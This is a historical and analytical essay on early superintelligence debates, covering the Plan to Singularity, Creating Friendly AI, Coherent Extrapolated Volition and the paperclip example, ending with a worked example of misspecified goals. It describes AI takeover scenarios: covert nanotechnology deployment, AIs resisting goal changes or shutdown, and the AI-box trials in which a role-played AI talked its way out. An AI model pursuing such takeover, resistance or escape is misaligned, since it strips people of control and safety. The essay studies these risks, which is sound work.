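Estimates of the brain's computing power made superintelligence look close. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the retina's computing power by comparing its work with that of computer-vision programs, then scaled up to the whole brain. He arrived at about ten trillion calculations a second, and expected personal computers to reach that by 2030. Bostrom's 1998 paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* added an estimate based on the brain's connections. It assumed 100 billion neurons with 5,000 synapses each, and 100 signals a second per synapse at about five bits per signal, which gives roughly 10^17 operations a second. His lower estimate, based on later work by Moravec, was 10^14. The thousandfold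 difference changed the forecast by only about 10 to 15 years, because computers were doubling in power every 12 to 18 months and ten doublings make a factor of a thousand. Bostrom expected hardware to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024, and argued that superintelligence would arrive within the first third of the 21st century.

Hardware estimates are a poor guide to when anyone will write the software. Vinge expected the software to take much longer, with many false starts. Some researchers he mentioned thought single neurons did far more computing than people generally believed, in which case the computers of 1992 might have been ten billion times too weak. Vinge also wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", which allows that it may be impossible.

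Even if the singularity is coming, it does not follow that well-meaning people should hurry to be first. Vinge concluded only that people could influence the initial conditions, and he compared this to starting an avalanche, where nobody can be sure what the right nudge is. Worley went further. He thought the chance of disaster was currently high, but saw no point in delay because research brought the singularity closer and also made it safer. That holds only if the same research does both. Someone who speeds up AI without learning to control it leaves everybody else less time to learn. And if several groups each hurry because the others might get there first, they create the race they fear. The group that leaves out the safeguards then has a better chance of winning, as Vinge's remark about rules implies.

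Yudkowsky cared less about who won than this argument would suggest, and worried more about a race against a different technology. His *Principles* required a Singularitarian to count another person's success as his own, and to share whatever fate he expected for the rest of humanity. Yudkowsky thought that differences between human ideologies would have almost no effect on a superintelligence. If that were true, it would hardly matter whether the builders meant well.

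### Ahead of nanotechnology

Drexler had described machines that would build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) expected powerful organisations to rush to turn these machines into weapons, and thought a war fought with them could kill everyone. He considered this more likely than "grey goo", an accident in which self-copying machines consume the whole planet. He guessed that nanotechnology had an even chance of arriving by 2010, and expected AI in 2020 and uploading in 2040 if work continued at its current pace. He concluded that somebody had to bring AI forward by ten years. He thought this was possible because software needs little investment and is easy to speed up, but that nobody could bring uploading forward by the thirty years required.

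Yudkowsky reasoned from expected value, which meant multiplying the probability of each future by how good or bad it is, adding up the results, and choosing the action with the highest total. In his example, one action leads to a 30 per cent chance of nanotechnological war and a 50 per cent chance of a singularity. For another action, the chances are 20 and 45 per cent. If the war is as bad as the singularity is good, the second action is better, even though it makes the singularity less likely. He admitted that he had never done these calculations for real decisions and relied on rough orders of magnitude.

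He refused to campaign for limits on nanotechnology instead. He thought that bans in the democracies would leave the work to rogue states and terrorists, and that a Congress that regulated nanotechnology would soon regulate AI as well. Another reason was that some transhumanists believed nanotechnology would save the world and AI would destroy it, so if each camp tried to suppress the other's work, both would lose.

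The deadline was wrong, since self-copying machines of Drexler's kind did not exist in 2010 and still do not. Yudkowsky had not said how he reached his dates, although the decision to hurry a dangerous project rested on them. Better forecasting would not have fixed another problem with the plan. In its last stage, the AI develops nanotechnology itself, probably within a couple of days, and secretly spreads it over the Earth to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots. Yudkowsky argued that nanotechnology was too dangerous for people to have, but his plan gave it to a machine that nobody had tested in that role. That makes sense only if the machine is more trustworthy than people, and the case for its good character was the weak one he had made in 1996.

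### Minds as successors

Some writers thought the machines were worth building even if they did not save us. Moravec called intelligent robots our "mind children" and expected them to outgrow us as children outgrow their parents. People would benefit from their work for a while and then fade away. He did not see this as a tragedy, because he thought the robots would carry human culture much further than human bodies could.

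Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born researcher, tried to evolve artificial brains in electronic hardware. In *The Artilect War*, published in 2005, he predicted that people would fight a war later this century over whether to build "artilects", his word for godlike artificial minds. He called those who wanted to build them Cosmists and their opponents Terrans, and thought billions of people might die. He was torn, but sided with the Cosmists because he thought never building such minds would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale.

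Yudkowsky held a version of this view in the late 1990s. In 1998 he wrote that every earlier generation had died and that humanity was certain to die out within a billion years, and he asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died "giving birth to something greater". In the *Principles* he suggested that all of humanity might share the singularity as a goal even if it was certain to exterminate everybody. In the paragraph before, he had said that all four of his grandparents were alive and that he would like them to live to see the singularity.

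The argument depends on the assumption that a machine could have more of whatever makes people valuable, which is usually taken to be intelligence. But a machine might outthink us at everything and have no experiences, no affection and no interest in anything we care about. The universe would then contain more intelligence and perhaps nothing of value. Moravec's comparison with children obscures this possibility, because children start out with human feelings and grow up among the people who raise them. The appeal to mortality fails because the fact that everybody dies eventually does not excuse killing anyone.

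Yudkowsky added that the odds of a bad outcome could vary between 0 and 90 per cent without much effect on his dedication. He saw this as a strength because it let him weigh arguments for and against without worrying about what he might find. But it also meant little he found could have changed his course.

### Merging with the machines

Kurzweil offered the most reassuring reason, and his books reached far more readers than the list ever had. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he argued that people misjudge the future because they expect progress to continue in a straight line, whereas computing power and other measures of technology multiply by a constant factor each year. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected machines to match human intelligence by 2029 and the singularity to follow in about 2045. He thought people would merge with machines rather than compete with them or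 be left behind. Tiny robots in the blood vessels of the brain would connect its neurons to computers, and the part of a person's thinking that ran on computers would grow each year.

But Kurzweil expected the biological part to stay much as it is while the machine part kept doubling. If the two start out equal, the machine part is about a thousand times larger after ten doublings, and the brain does about 0.1 per cent of the thinking. Whether the person has kept up or has gradually been replaced then depends on what makes somebody the same person. Kurzweil answered that a person is a pattern, not a particular piece of matter, and so can move to new hardware a little at a time. Vinge, who was less comfortable, wrote that a mind that never grew would resemble a repeating tape after a few thousand years, but that a mind that did grow might one day have little fellow feeling for its original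 self.

Merging with AI might also take too long. Connecting brains to computers requires surgery, trials and knowledge of the brain's fine structure, while a program can change overnight. If AI improves as fast as Kurzweil thought, people may have to deal with advanced AI long before they are able to merge with it.

### What the plan proposed

*The Plan to Singularity* shows what these reasons led to in practice. Yudkowsky got the idea for it before dawn on 28 April 1999, when he saw a path from a programming language he was designing to a "seed AI". This would be a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but understands its own design well enough to improve it, then uses the added intelligence to improve it again. Yudkowsky did not believe that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would be enough. He thought a mind needed a huge amount of brilliant hand-written code,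 more than any one group could pay for. (The AI systems of the 2020s are much closer to the recipe he rejected.) So he proposed to found an industry that would do most of the work for commercial reasons. Its main selling point would be cheaper and more reliable software. The industry would pass through several stages:

1. Programmers write Flare Zero, a simple version of the new language, and Aicore One, an open-source AI framework. Anyone can add modules to Aicore for subjects such as chess or cash flow.
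2. They complete the Flare language and build Aicore into it, so that it has some common sense and can catch programmers' mistakes.
3. They release Aicore Two, and copies of it around the world share what they learn in a "Planetary AI Pool".
4. A "self-optimizing compiler" learns to translate any program into faster code, including its own.
5. Aicore Three links its modules together without human help.
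6. Researchers use all this to build Elisson, the seed AI.

Yudkowsky set 2010 as the target but preferred 2005. He hoped to release Flare Zero within a year, but did not expect Aicore One to have a substantial number of users for at least four years. He admitted that this made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch unrealistic". The other stages would have to fit into the remaining six years. He estimated that he needed about $100,000 to start, and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years. At the end, the team might rent a supercomputer for a few days for a couple of million dollars. He thought Elisson would probably shoot past human intelligence, then take charge using a small nanotechnology laboratory in the basement.

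In an earlier version of the plan, Elisson would run on computers all over the internet. Yudkowsky (1999) described this version in *Re: Singularity?* to a list member who had asked about surviving the singularity. Another member, Eugene Leitl, had answered that people would have to cross "a sea of turmoil". Yudkowsky replied that with a worldwide network, the code for a seed AI and a badly secured nanotechnology laboratory, everything would be over before anyone had time to panic. He later dropped the internet from the plan, mainly because such a public effort would attract protesters and regulators.

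He thought a good deal about how to avoid them. He wanted the project to recruit programmers and rich technology enthusiasts, and preferably to finish without becoming a public issue. It was to keep copies of its work abroad and be ready to move to Australia or go underground if a government banned it. He told supporters never to lie, but allowed them to leave the most shocking ideas out of introductory articles. A mild article from these years may therefore not express everything its author believed.

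Yudkowsky did include some precautions. Aicore Two was to have a simple goal system in case a machine took off early, and Aicore Three a fuller one, with almost all the safeguards a real AI would need. But he left the final machine's goals to the engineers. His "nightmare scenario" was a board of directors that lost its nerve at the last moment or demanded something like Asimov's laws, and he wanted the staff to be free to walk out with the code if that happened. He did not want voters, governments or even a committee of Singularitarians to decide. He thought whoever knew the program best would be unlikely to do anything "blatantly suicidal" on purpose. That may be true, but it doesn't protect against mistakes like the one that bankrupted the owner of Norbert Wiener's bottle factory.

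Nobody built Aicore or Elisson. After the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, Yudkowsky added a note saying that much of the plan was obsolete. The institute intended to write a seed AI in three stages with a private team, and might not need an industry.

### Transhumanists who disagreed

The plan had critics inside the movement from the start, some of whom objected to its tone as much as its content. In late 1996, while helping to draft a form letter about the singularity, Yudkowsky asked people to leave out the word "Extropian" because they were promoting the idea and "not the cult phenomenon". Twirlip of Greymist (1996), in *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, replied that "singularity" might be a poetic word, no more exact than "sunrise". The writer knew Vinge's work, having adapted the pen name from a character in one of his novels.

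A few days later the two were arguing under the heading "Singularity-worship". Twirlip objected, as Yudkowsky quoted him, that Yudkowsky could not know that intelligence would keep rising beyond the human level, since it might level off at some universal limit. Yudkowsky answered that a mind with enough computing power could take in all human knowledge at a glance, as we take in a picture, and that our brains could imitate its thoughts only through billions of years of labour. Twirlip of Greymist (1996), in *Re: Singularity-worship*, treated this as a concession, because if a slow human could in principle follow the thought, it was not strictly incomprehensible. The objection is fair in principle, but it would be little help to anyone who had to deal with such a mind within a human lifetime. The charge of worship applied better to Yudkowsky's certainty that the Powers would be good, and he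 admitted that his earlier statements must have sounded like pure faith. His 1996 essay had explained why it was futile to discuss life after the singularity, but two years later Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, published a series of "educated guesses" about it.

Robin Hanson, an economist on the list, accepted that machines might one day think and had written about an economy of uploaded minds in *Extropy*. He doubted that one invention would suddenly transform everything. In a 1998 paper he argued that economic growth could become explosive only if a new technology greatly raised the return on even the world's worst investments. The technology would have to improve almost every kind of capital, which a clever machine in one laboratory would not do by itself. From historical trends, he expected fast growth to begin in about a century and a half. Max More objected the same year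 that a superintelligent machine would still have to work through slow people, firms and institutions. In a 2002 debate with Kurzweil, More preferred to speak of a "surge" into a posthuman future.

This disagreement depended on how much harder each improvement is than the last. Worley asked readers to imagine an AI that designs a processor twice as fast as its own, moves onto it, and then designs the next one in half the time. If the first design takes a year, the following ones take half a year, a quarter and so on. Since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2, the machine goes through infinitely many improvements in two years. But this assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought. If each takes twice as much thought as the last, the faster processor only offsets the extra work, so every doubling takes a year, which is ordinary exponential growth. If each takes four times as much, the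 doublings take one year, then two, then four, and progress slows down.

Nobody on the list could say which case was realistic. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) still treated the question as open, and proposed that each side state its assumptions as a curve and test them against history. By then his exchanges with Hanson on the matter filled a book, and the two still disagreed. A blog post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, offers one piece of evidence for the doubters. For more than thirty years the computing power and algorithms behind chess programs improved exponentially, but the programs' ratings rose roughly in a straight line. A player with a lead of 100 rating points wins about 64 per cent of the time, however strong both players are. The programs still overtook every human player, so gradual progress can surpass people too, although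 it gives them more time to notice.

Other transhumanists would have preferred to start by enhancing human beings. Vinge thought this might well be easier, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a mind. He suggested chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, better ways for groups to work over networks, and slow connections between computers and the brain that would at first help stroke patients. He had hoped this approach would also be clearly safer, but could not convince himself that it was. He wrote that a few enhanced people would make "a rather sinister elite", and that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one shaped by millions of years of deadly competition.

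Yudkowsky had once worked on human enhancement. The second web page he announced in 1996 was a guide to it, based on "Algernon's Law", which held that any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage. If a small change made people cleverer without any drawback, evolution would probably have made it already. That counts against easy improvements through drugs or single genes, but much less against electronic implants, which evolution could not have tried. By the time of the plan, his main objection to enhancement was that it would take too long. He doubted that it mattered whether a superior mind had begun as a human baby or as a program. Even if uploads were likely to be nicer, he argued, their supporters should not obstruct AI, because a quarrel would delay both and nanotechnology would arrive first. His case against waiting for human enhancement depended almost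 entirely on that deadline.

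## How would-be builders came to fear their own project, 1996 to 2004

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, who later took the name Atkins, incorporated the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in the US state of Georgia on 27 July 2000. Some accounts say June, but *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes the institute's own page and a tax return, which both give July. According to the return, the institute's purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Charities file such returns after the year has ended, so the wording probably dates from 2001, and "Friendly" may not have been part of the original purpose.

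The Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, an April 2001 notice from Yudkowsky, is blunter. The Singularity Institute's long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity" by designing and teaching the seed AI that would become the first mind beyond the human level. Within a year of its founding, the institute was also starting to promote Friendly AI to other projects, warning them about the kind of machine it planned to build itself.

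### The case for giving the machine no values

In 1996 Yudkowsky had argued that a clever enough mind would look for a goal that needs no further justification, and would therefore be ethical. His essay "Coding a Transhuman AI", first published in 1998, turned this into a design by adding a kind of wager. If no goals really have value, it makes no difference what the machine does, so the machine loses nothing by assuming that some do and trying to find out which. It could start with the single interim goal of discovering what is worth doing, and its makers would not have to supply any values.

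That March, Fabulich (1999) pointed out to the Extropians' list in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)* that the wager leaves out the possibility that a goal can have value to one agent and to nobody else. If human goals are like that, people have a great deal to lose from a machine that ignores them, even if there is no objective morality.

Bostrom had already disputed a different step, and Yudkowsky (1998) answered him point by point on 6 December. Bostrom granted that a superintelligence should be able to recognise what is good, but not that it would necessarily want to act accordingly. Some very intelligent people are also very wicked, and he did not see why that should stop being possible above a certain level of intelligence. He wanted the makers to build in strong moral drives and link them to a moral system that placed great value on human survival.

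Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer". He asked Bostrom to define "human", and imagined a machine whose definition was too rigid. It would keep people alive for trillions of years and forbid them to upload or even relieve their boredom, leaving them screaming. He thought any error in the original goals would either cancel out or grow in ways nobody could predict. He gave such built-in constraints a 1 per cent chance of producing a paradise where the alternative was extermination. He wrote that the AI should look for correct answers rather than a particular set of answers, and even thought it would be immoral to ensure that superintelligences were kind to people.

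By 1998 Yudkowsky understood well how a goal such as protecting human life could go wrong in a machine that took it literally. His example is close to Williamson's humanoids. But he used it as a reason to give the machine no human goals at all, because he expected it to find the truth and follow it. He later rejected this reasoning, but he already saw its risk. If superintelligences turned out not to be bound by morality, he told Bostrom, "we have a REAL problem", and he saw no way of finding out "short of trying it".

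In January 1999 Yudkowsky told the list that he had no idea what the objective morality was, and that he was building superintelligences so that they could tell him. A day later he suggested defining objective morality as "the set of choices made by an SI [superintelligence]". By that definition a superintelligence can't do wrong, whatever it does to people. He hoped that all superintelligences would make the same choice, or at least that some choices would turn out to be objectively wrong, but a definition can't guarantee either.

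Yudkowsky showed the first clear sign of doubt that November, in a reply to Hal Finney, a programmer known for his work on encryption. Finney had written that people who did not believe in absolute morality would see the plan as building an unachievable goal into a superintelligence. They would consider this highly dangerous and might well oppose it. Yudkowsky replied that he had been thinking about that, and that he no longer trusted his own idea of objective morality enough to be sure he could tell an AI what to look for. He suggested that perhaps the AI should aim to act intelligently until it found a better goal, but admitted he didn't know how to define intelligent behaviour either. The more he thought about it, the more he wondered whether he was asking the right questions.

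The next morning Yudkowsky wrote that his logic was sound for a human being but "too crystalline" to put straight into a machine. The machine would also need the common sense not to do dumb things like "converting the entire Universe into a set of regular polyhedra". Bostrom's paperclip example, about four years later, describes the same kind of disaster. Yudkowsky still thought such a disaster would come from stupidity, which a better design would cure. He had not yet accepted that a machine might understand everything and still have the goal of making polyhedra.

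### *Creating Friendly AI*

Eighteen months later Yudkowsky had written *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), an almost book-length work on how to give an AI good aims. He ruled out any safeguard that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, since such a safeguard would fail once the AI became more intelligent or learned the truth. He also advised designers to assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force.

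The central idea of the design was that the AI should treat its current description of Friendliness as an approximation to something outside itself. Yudkowsky wanted it to treat what the programmers told it as evidence about that thing. If they told it that it had misunderstood them, it would accept the correction as a way to get closer to its own goal. In an ordinary program, the goal is whatever the code states, so a machine that reads its own code has no reason to suspect a mistake.

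Yudkowsky wanted the AI to learn what had shaped the programmers' moral judgements. It could then work out answers they had never given, and discount judgements that came from a bias they would disown. It would also know that fallible people had written it, so it would treat a mistake in its goal system as a mistake rather than an order. He added more ordinary precautions, including several layers of mistake detection and a "flight recorder" in the hardware.

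This approach explains why Yudkowsky refused a fixed list of rules. He imagined a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. A rule to drive on the right would build one party's factual belief into the machine, where it would stay even if it was false. An AI that understood the rule's purpose could check which side was safer. No list could cover every situation either, because the same AI might manage a city's traffic one year and all the matter in the solar system later. A list would also preserve its writers' moral mistakes. Yudkowsky's ideal AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers had been wrong about what that was, and would redesign itself if somebody wrote a better book called *Creating Friendlier AI*.

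The Riemann hypothesis example appears here as an objection a sceptic might raise to a one-paragraph definition of Friendliness. Yudkowsky replied that the example upsets people only because everyone in the audience, including the sceptic, knows that turning the solar system into a computer is unfriendly. He added that if an AI could fully understand whatever in people makes that judgement, there might be no need to compromise.

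But as Bostrom had pointed out in 1998, a machine might understand perfectly why people object to being turned into hardware and do it anyway. The design solves this problem only if the programmers first manage to make their intentions the AI's target, because all later corrections depend on that. The book described what such a goal system should do but did not supply one that worked. Still, the design improved on a plan that had left values out, and an announcement on the Foresight Institute's site called it the first specific proposal of design features for a benevolent AI. Drexler praised it, as did Ben Goertzel, an AI developer who would soon argue with Yudkowsky about what to do next.

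### Joy's call to stop, and Bostrom's list of disasters

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had meanwhile proposed that nobody should build such things, in his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000. A conversation with Kurzweil in a hotel bar had alarmed him, and he then read Kurzweil and Moravec. Joy feared robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology mainly because their products could copy themselves and because small groups would need only knowledge to use these technologies. He called for "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of the knowledge behind them. The American decision to give up biological weapons encouraged him, but he admitted that verifying compliance would be very hard.

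In a 2012 paper, Muehlhauser and Helm cite Joy alongside Bostrom and Yudkowsky for the claim that an unstoppable AI with the wrong goals could be disastrous. Joy worried that robots would displace people, but he said little about their goals, and his remedy would prevent the disaster whatever the machine's goals were.

The transhumanists rejected relinquishment. Yudkowsky put a minus sign beside the heading for it in *Creating Friendly AI*, and gave regulation a minus sign too. Bostrom replied in "Existential Risks" (2002) that it was probably impossible to prevent a technology with large commercial potential in a world of many independent powers. He thought people might still influence the order in which technologies arrived, so they should speed up protective ones and slow down dangerous ones. Joy could have answered that governments able to change the order could also impose a long delay.

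"Existential Risks" placed badly specified software among other dangers to humanity. Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens to annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or to curtail its potential permanently and drastically. He sorted such risks into four classes, and ranked the sudden disasters roughly by how likely he thought they were to cause extinction. "Badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in. His example was a version of the Riemann hypothesis story, in which the machine kills the person who set it the problem because its makers mistakenly made a subgoal its top goal. He thought it would be misguided to put the total chance of existential disaster below 25 per cent, but he called this a subjective opinion and did not calculate it.

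In the 1998 discussions, Bostrom had already written that humankind should "ultimately" build a superintelligence, and hoped that by then people would have thought through what could go wrong. He came to fear the project without reversing this position, which he held for years while Yudkowsky moved towards it.

### The paperclips

Bostrom's paperclip machine comes from a short 2003 conference paper, "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence". He first says that a superintelligence could have a completely arbitrary goal, such as making "as many paperclips as possible", and would resist any attempt to change it. He returns to the example when he discusses how the project could fail. A well-meaning team of programmers might make a big mistake in designing the goal system and produce a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips, and which starts transforming "first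 all of earth and then increasing portions of space into paperclip manufacturing facilities".

Some details of Bostrom's paperclip story come from versions later than the 2003 paper. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the AI manages production in a factory, and somebody has given it the goal of making as many paperclips as it can, whereas nobody in the paper asks for paperclips. In an interview the same year, Bostrom added that the machine would prefer a world without humans, because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain atoms it could use. People often quote that remark as if it came from the 2003 paper. The paper does not mention human bodies as raw material, though people could hardly survive the loss of the Earth.

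In the factory version, the machine pursues the goal its owners chose, so the obvious lesson is that they should have worded it better. In the 2003 version, the mistake is somewhere in the design of the goal system, and better wording might not have helped. Yudkowsky used paperclips in the same way on the Extropians' list in March 2003, so it is unclear who thought of the example first. He has since said that he meant a machine that ends up with a goal nobody gave it, which would make the example a case of a wrongly learned goal.

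Later readers also tend to forget the paper's conclusion. Bostrom proposed giving the superintelligence philanthropy as its top goal, and argued that a mind that started out friendly would not deliberately make itself unfriendly. Like Yudkowsky in 1999, he wanted superintelligence to arrive before nanotechnology, and he concluded that the way to minimise the overall risk was to build it "with great care, as soon as possible". Bostrom added the call for care but didn't say how much time it should take, although his advice depended on the answer.

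### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

By 2004 Yudkowsky no longer expected a machine to find morality by itself. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which he wrote that May, he tried to say what a Friendly AI should aim at. He warned that the text would be out of date by late June, and later added that it had taken two days. He wrote that defining Friendliness was a life-or-death problem but not *the* life-or-death problem, because making a machine that keeps to any definition was a further technical problem.

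The basic step is to separate what people ask for from what they would want with better information. If Fred asks for box A because he wants a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, giving him box B follows his volition rather than his words. Yudkowsky proposed to extend this to everything people want. The AI would predict what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would base this prediction on the minds of all living human beings, not just its programmers or their country. It would then act on wishes that most of these improved selves share and few strongly oppose, and leave things alone where the predictions conflicted.

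Yudkowsky wanted to keep a small group of programmers from imposing their own values on the future, which is roughly what Bostrom had asked programmers to do in 1998. He also wanted to give people less reason to fight over who builds the machine, since the answer should be the same whoever does. Because the prediction includes how people would change their minds, it would not lock in the morality of 2004.

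He raised several difficulties himself. A prediction of what a person would have wanted might spread over many possible futures without settling on one. It might also run into contradictions in what the person wants now. Or it might end up so far from the person's present views that nobody could explain it to them, and they might experience their own improved wish as tyranny. He took seriously the possibility that humanity's extrapolated wish would be terrible. One safeguard he considered was a "Last Judge", a person who could look at the predicted outcome and veto it, but not amend it. The veto would give one person some of the power over everyone else that the scheme was meant to remove, and that person would have to judge a future designed by a far cleverer mind.

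Goertzel had published an objection to the main step three months earlier. In 2003 Yudkowsky had been arguing that an AI should be "humane", meaning roughly what humans wish they were, and not merely human. Goertzel (2004), in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, pointed out that most people would count belief in God as part of that, and he did not want to pass it on to an AI. Asking what humans would wish if they were wiser requires a definition of "wiser", which takes an ethical standard beyond anything people now are or wish to be. To avoid this problem, the 2004 wording lets people's own wishes determine what counts as an improvement. The programmers must still decide which improvements to apply, in what order and how far, and a different order may lead the same person to different wishes. Goertzel had noticed this as well, and suspected that the result would depend on the algorithm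 that added up everybody's wishes.

### Goertzel's case for going ahead

Goertzel saw two main options. People could build an "AI Big Brother", a stable dictator that would keep the peace and prevent anyone from creating dangerous technology, or an "AI Buddha", which would rewrite itself repeatedly until it was vastly superintelligent. He tentatively preferred the second. He wanted to build ethical principles into the architecture of his own system, Novamente, and teach it good behaviour as it developed.

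Goertzel proposed three values for the machine to maximise together: happiness, growth and choice. Maximising happiness alone might lead to a universe consisting of one endless wave of pleasure. Maximising only happiness and growth would allow the machine to painlessly destroy unhappy or unproductive minds and replace them with better ones, and Goertzel remarked that humans were "basically begging to be transcended". So he added choice, but it was only one of three quantities to maximise. If a person's wish to go on living conflicted with another being's wishes, the machine would favour whichever led to more happiness and growth. Goertzel openly acknowledged that his AI would therefore take human survival into account without guaranteeing it.

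He wanted much more research before anyone launched such a machine, mostly on AIs that were primitive by comparison but well ahead of anything in 2004. Without it, he thought, people could not understand the risks of either option. He disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about where that knowledge would come from. Experiments on weak systems can correct a theory that no longer matches how real machines work. But a weak system may behave well only because it lacks the ability to behave badly, so its good behaviour is limited evidence of how a strong one would behave.

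Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, made a more practical argument in a 2008 comment on Yudkowsky's post *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He wrote that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete design would probably miss important things. Solving it would also take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a team that insisted on solving it first was unlikely to win the race. Another reader replied that getting there faster is pointless unless you know the result will be good. Both may be right, in which case the first powerful AI will probably come from a team that doesn't know whether it will be good.

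### What Yudkowsky remembered

In the post, Yudkowsky wrote that in late 2002 he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and saw that, so far as they were coherent enough to do anything, they would have killed everyone. By 2001 he had accepted that making an AI friendly would take work, but he had not really believed he could fail. Now he understood that "Nature was allowed to kill me", however good his arguments for taking the risk. He thought it would be vain to say that he had almost destroyed the world, but too easy to excuse himself because he had never had code ready to run. He decided that he had to stop and say he was not ready to write any code, although he would lose status among AI researchers.

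The older documents confirm much of this. His messages of 1998 show the confidence he describes, and his remark about "trying it" is worse than anything he admits to in the post. The record of 2001 also shows that noticing the problem had not slowed him down, since the institute started work on the Flare programming language in July, five weeks after *Creating Friendly AI* came out. The record also shows a change after 2002. The institute cancelled Flare in 2003, and that April Yudkowsky told supporters he hoped to write a book on rationality. But he meant the book to attract "extremely bright programmers", so he had only postponed the coding.

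The date has less support. One reader of the post quoted a message Yudkowsky wrote on 9 December 2002, which said he would welcome research on enhancing human intelligence if anyone would fund it with at least $100 million a year. He defended the institute's choice of AI on the grounds that nobody would, and that computers kept getting faster. The reader could not tell whether Yudkowsky wrote this before or after his realisation, and the text doesn't make it clear.

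The post also makes the change look more sudden and more solitary than it was. Yudkowsky writes that "unspoken doubts" broke through all at once, but he had voiced some of them on a public list in November 1999, when Finney pressed him, and Bostrom had given him the main objection a year earlier. He mentions neither man in the post. In March and July 2002 he had also played an AI locked in a box, in typed conversations with two volunteers who were supposed to keep it there, and both let him out. He never published the conversations, and two trials are too few to show much about containment, but they show that he was thinking hard about untrustworthy AI months before late 2002. In other posts from that autumn he describes an intermediate stage around 2000, when he began to design a morality for AI as a fallback. This account fits the messages better.

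Nobody can check what he says about his motives, such as his fear of losing status or a childhood faith in technology. By 2008 he had a reason to tell the story, since he was asking people to support an institute that wrote little code and told other builders they were reckless. His own past recklessness made that warning more credible. Some readers were unimpressed, and one complained that a position nobody can test cannot publicly fail. But few people would invent a past in which they had planned to build something that would kill everyone, and the archives show that he did not invent it.

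His change of mind did not make him an opponent of superintelligence. The institute kept its original stated purpose, to create a self-improving AI, until 2006. Its new purpose was to develop an artificial general intelligence that was "safe, stable and self-modifying". The institute turned against development only many years later.

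## The argument that a small error in a goal could do great harm

By 2004 Bostrom and Yudkowsky both believed that a superintelligent machine with the wrong goal could kill everyone, but they had argued for this mostly with examples such as the paperclips. Over the next ten years they and others spelled out the reasoning. It comes down to five premises:

1. The goal, as its makers write it, leaves out something that people value.
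2. A strong optimiser, meaning a system that is very good at finding ways to raise its score, pushes whatever the goal leaves out to an extreme.
3. Most goals give a capable system reason to acquire resources and to avoid being stopped.
4. Intelligence does not by itself bring good goals.
5. People could not easily correct a very capable system.

If all of these premises hold, a very capable system with an incomplete goal will probably do great harm, even if its code has no errors and its owners mean well. The argument does not establish whether anyone will build such a system. Some premises are much easier to check than others. Simple arithmetic can show what happens to the things a goal leaves out, but any claim about whether people could correct a machine far more capable than themselves is a forecast.

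### What happens to the things a goal leaves out

As an illustration, suppose a system runs a town and divides 100 units of resources between people's safety, s, and their freedom, f, so that s + f = 100. People need both, and their welfare is the square root of s × f. The town council tells the system to raise s but forgets to mention f.

| Safety (s) | Freedom (f) | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (start) | 70 | 45.8 |
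| 50 | 50 | 50.0 |
| 60 | 40 | 49.0 |
| 70 | 30 | 45.8 |
| 90 | 10 | 30.0 |
| 99 | 1 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

The first twenty units that the system moves make people better off, and a council that checked the results at this stage would conclude that it had chosen a good goal. At 60 units people are still better off than at the start, and at 70 they are back where they began. After that, welfare falls faster and faster. Moving from 50 to 60 units lowers welfare by one point, but moving the last unit lowers it by almost ten. So the results of weak optimisation are a poor guide to what a strong optimiser will do with the same goal.

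The damage also depends on the kind of mistake, even among mistakes that look small. Suppose the council remembers freedom but undervalues it slightly, and tells the system to maximise s + 0.9f. Each unit moved from freedom to safety raises the score by 0.1, so the system moves all of them, and welfare is again 0. But if the council understands that people need both and only gets the balance wrong, it might tell the system to maximise s^0.6 × f^0.4. The system then stops at s = 60, and welfare is one point below its maximum.

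Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a more general result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the goal they give a machine includes only some of them. More of each attribute is better, but resources are limited, and each attribute has a minimum. Their first theorem states that if the machine's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute the goal omits will be at its minimum. Otherwise, the machine could lower an omitted attribute a little, use the freed resources to raise one the goal includes, and get a higher score, so it would not have settled.

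That doesn't necessarily make people worse off, because the omitted attribute might matter little. The second theorem gives conditions under which optimising any incomplete goal eventually pushes welfare below any given level. The main condition is that, for every level of welfare, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact. Roughly, this means that if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or worse than that level. The other condition is that the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough. If both hold, the result applies whichever optimisation method the machine uses. The town fits the first theorem, since freedom falls to 0, but not the second, because its welfare cannot fall below 0.

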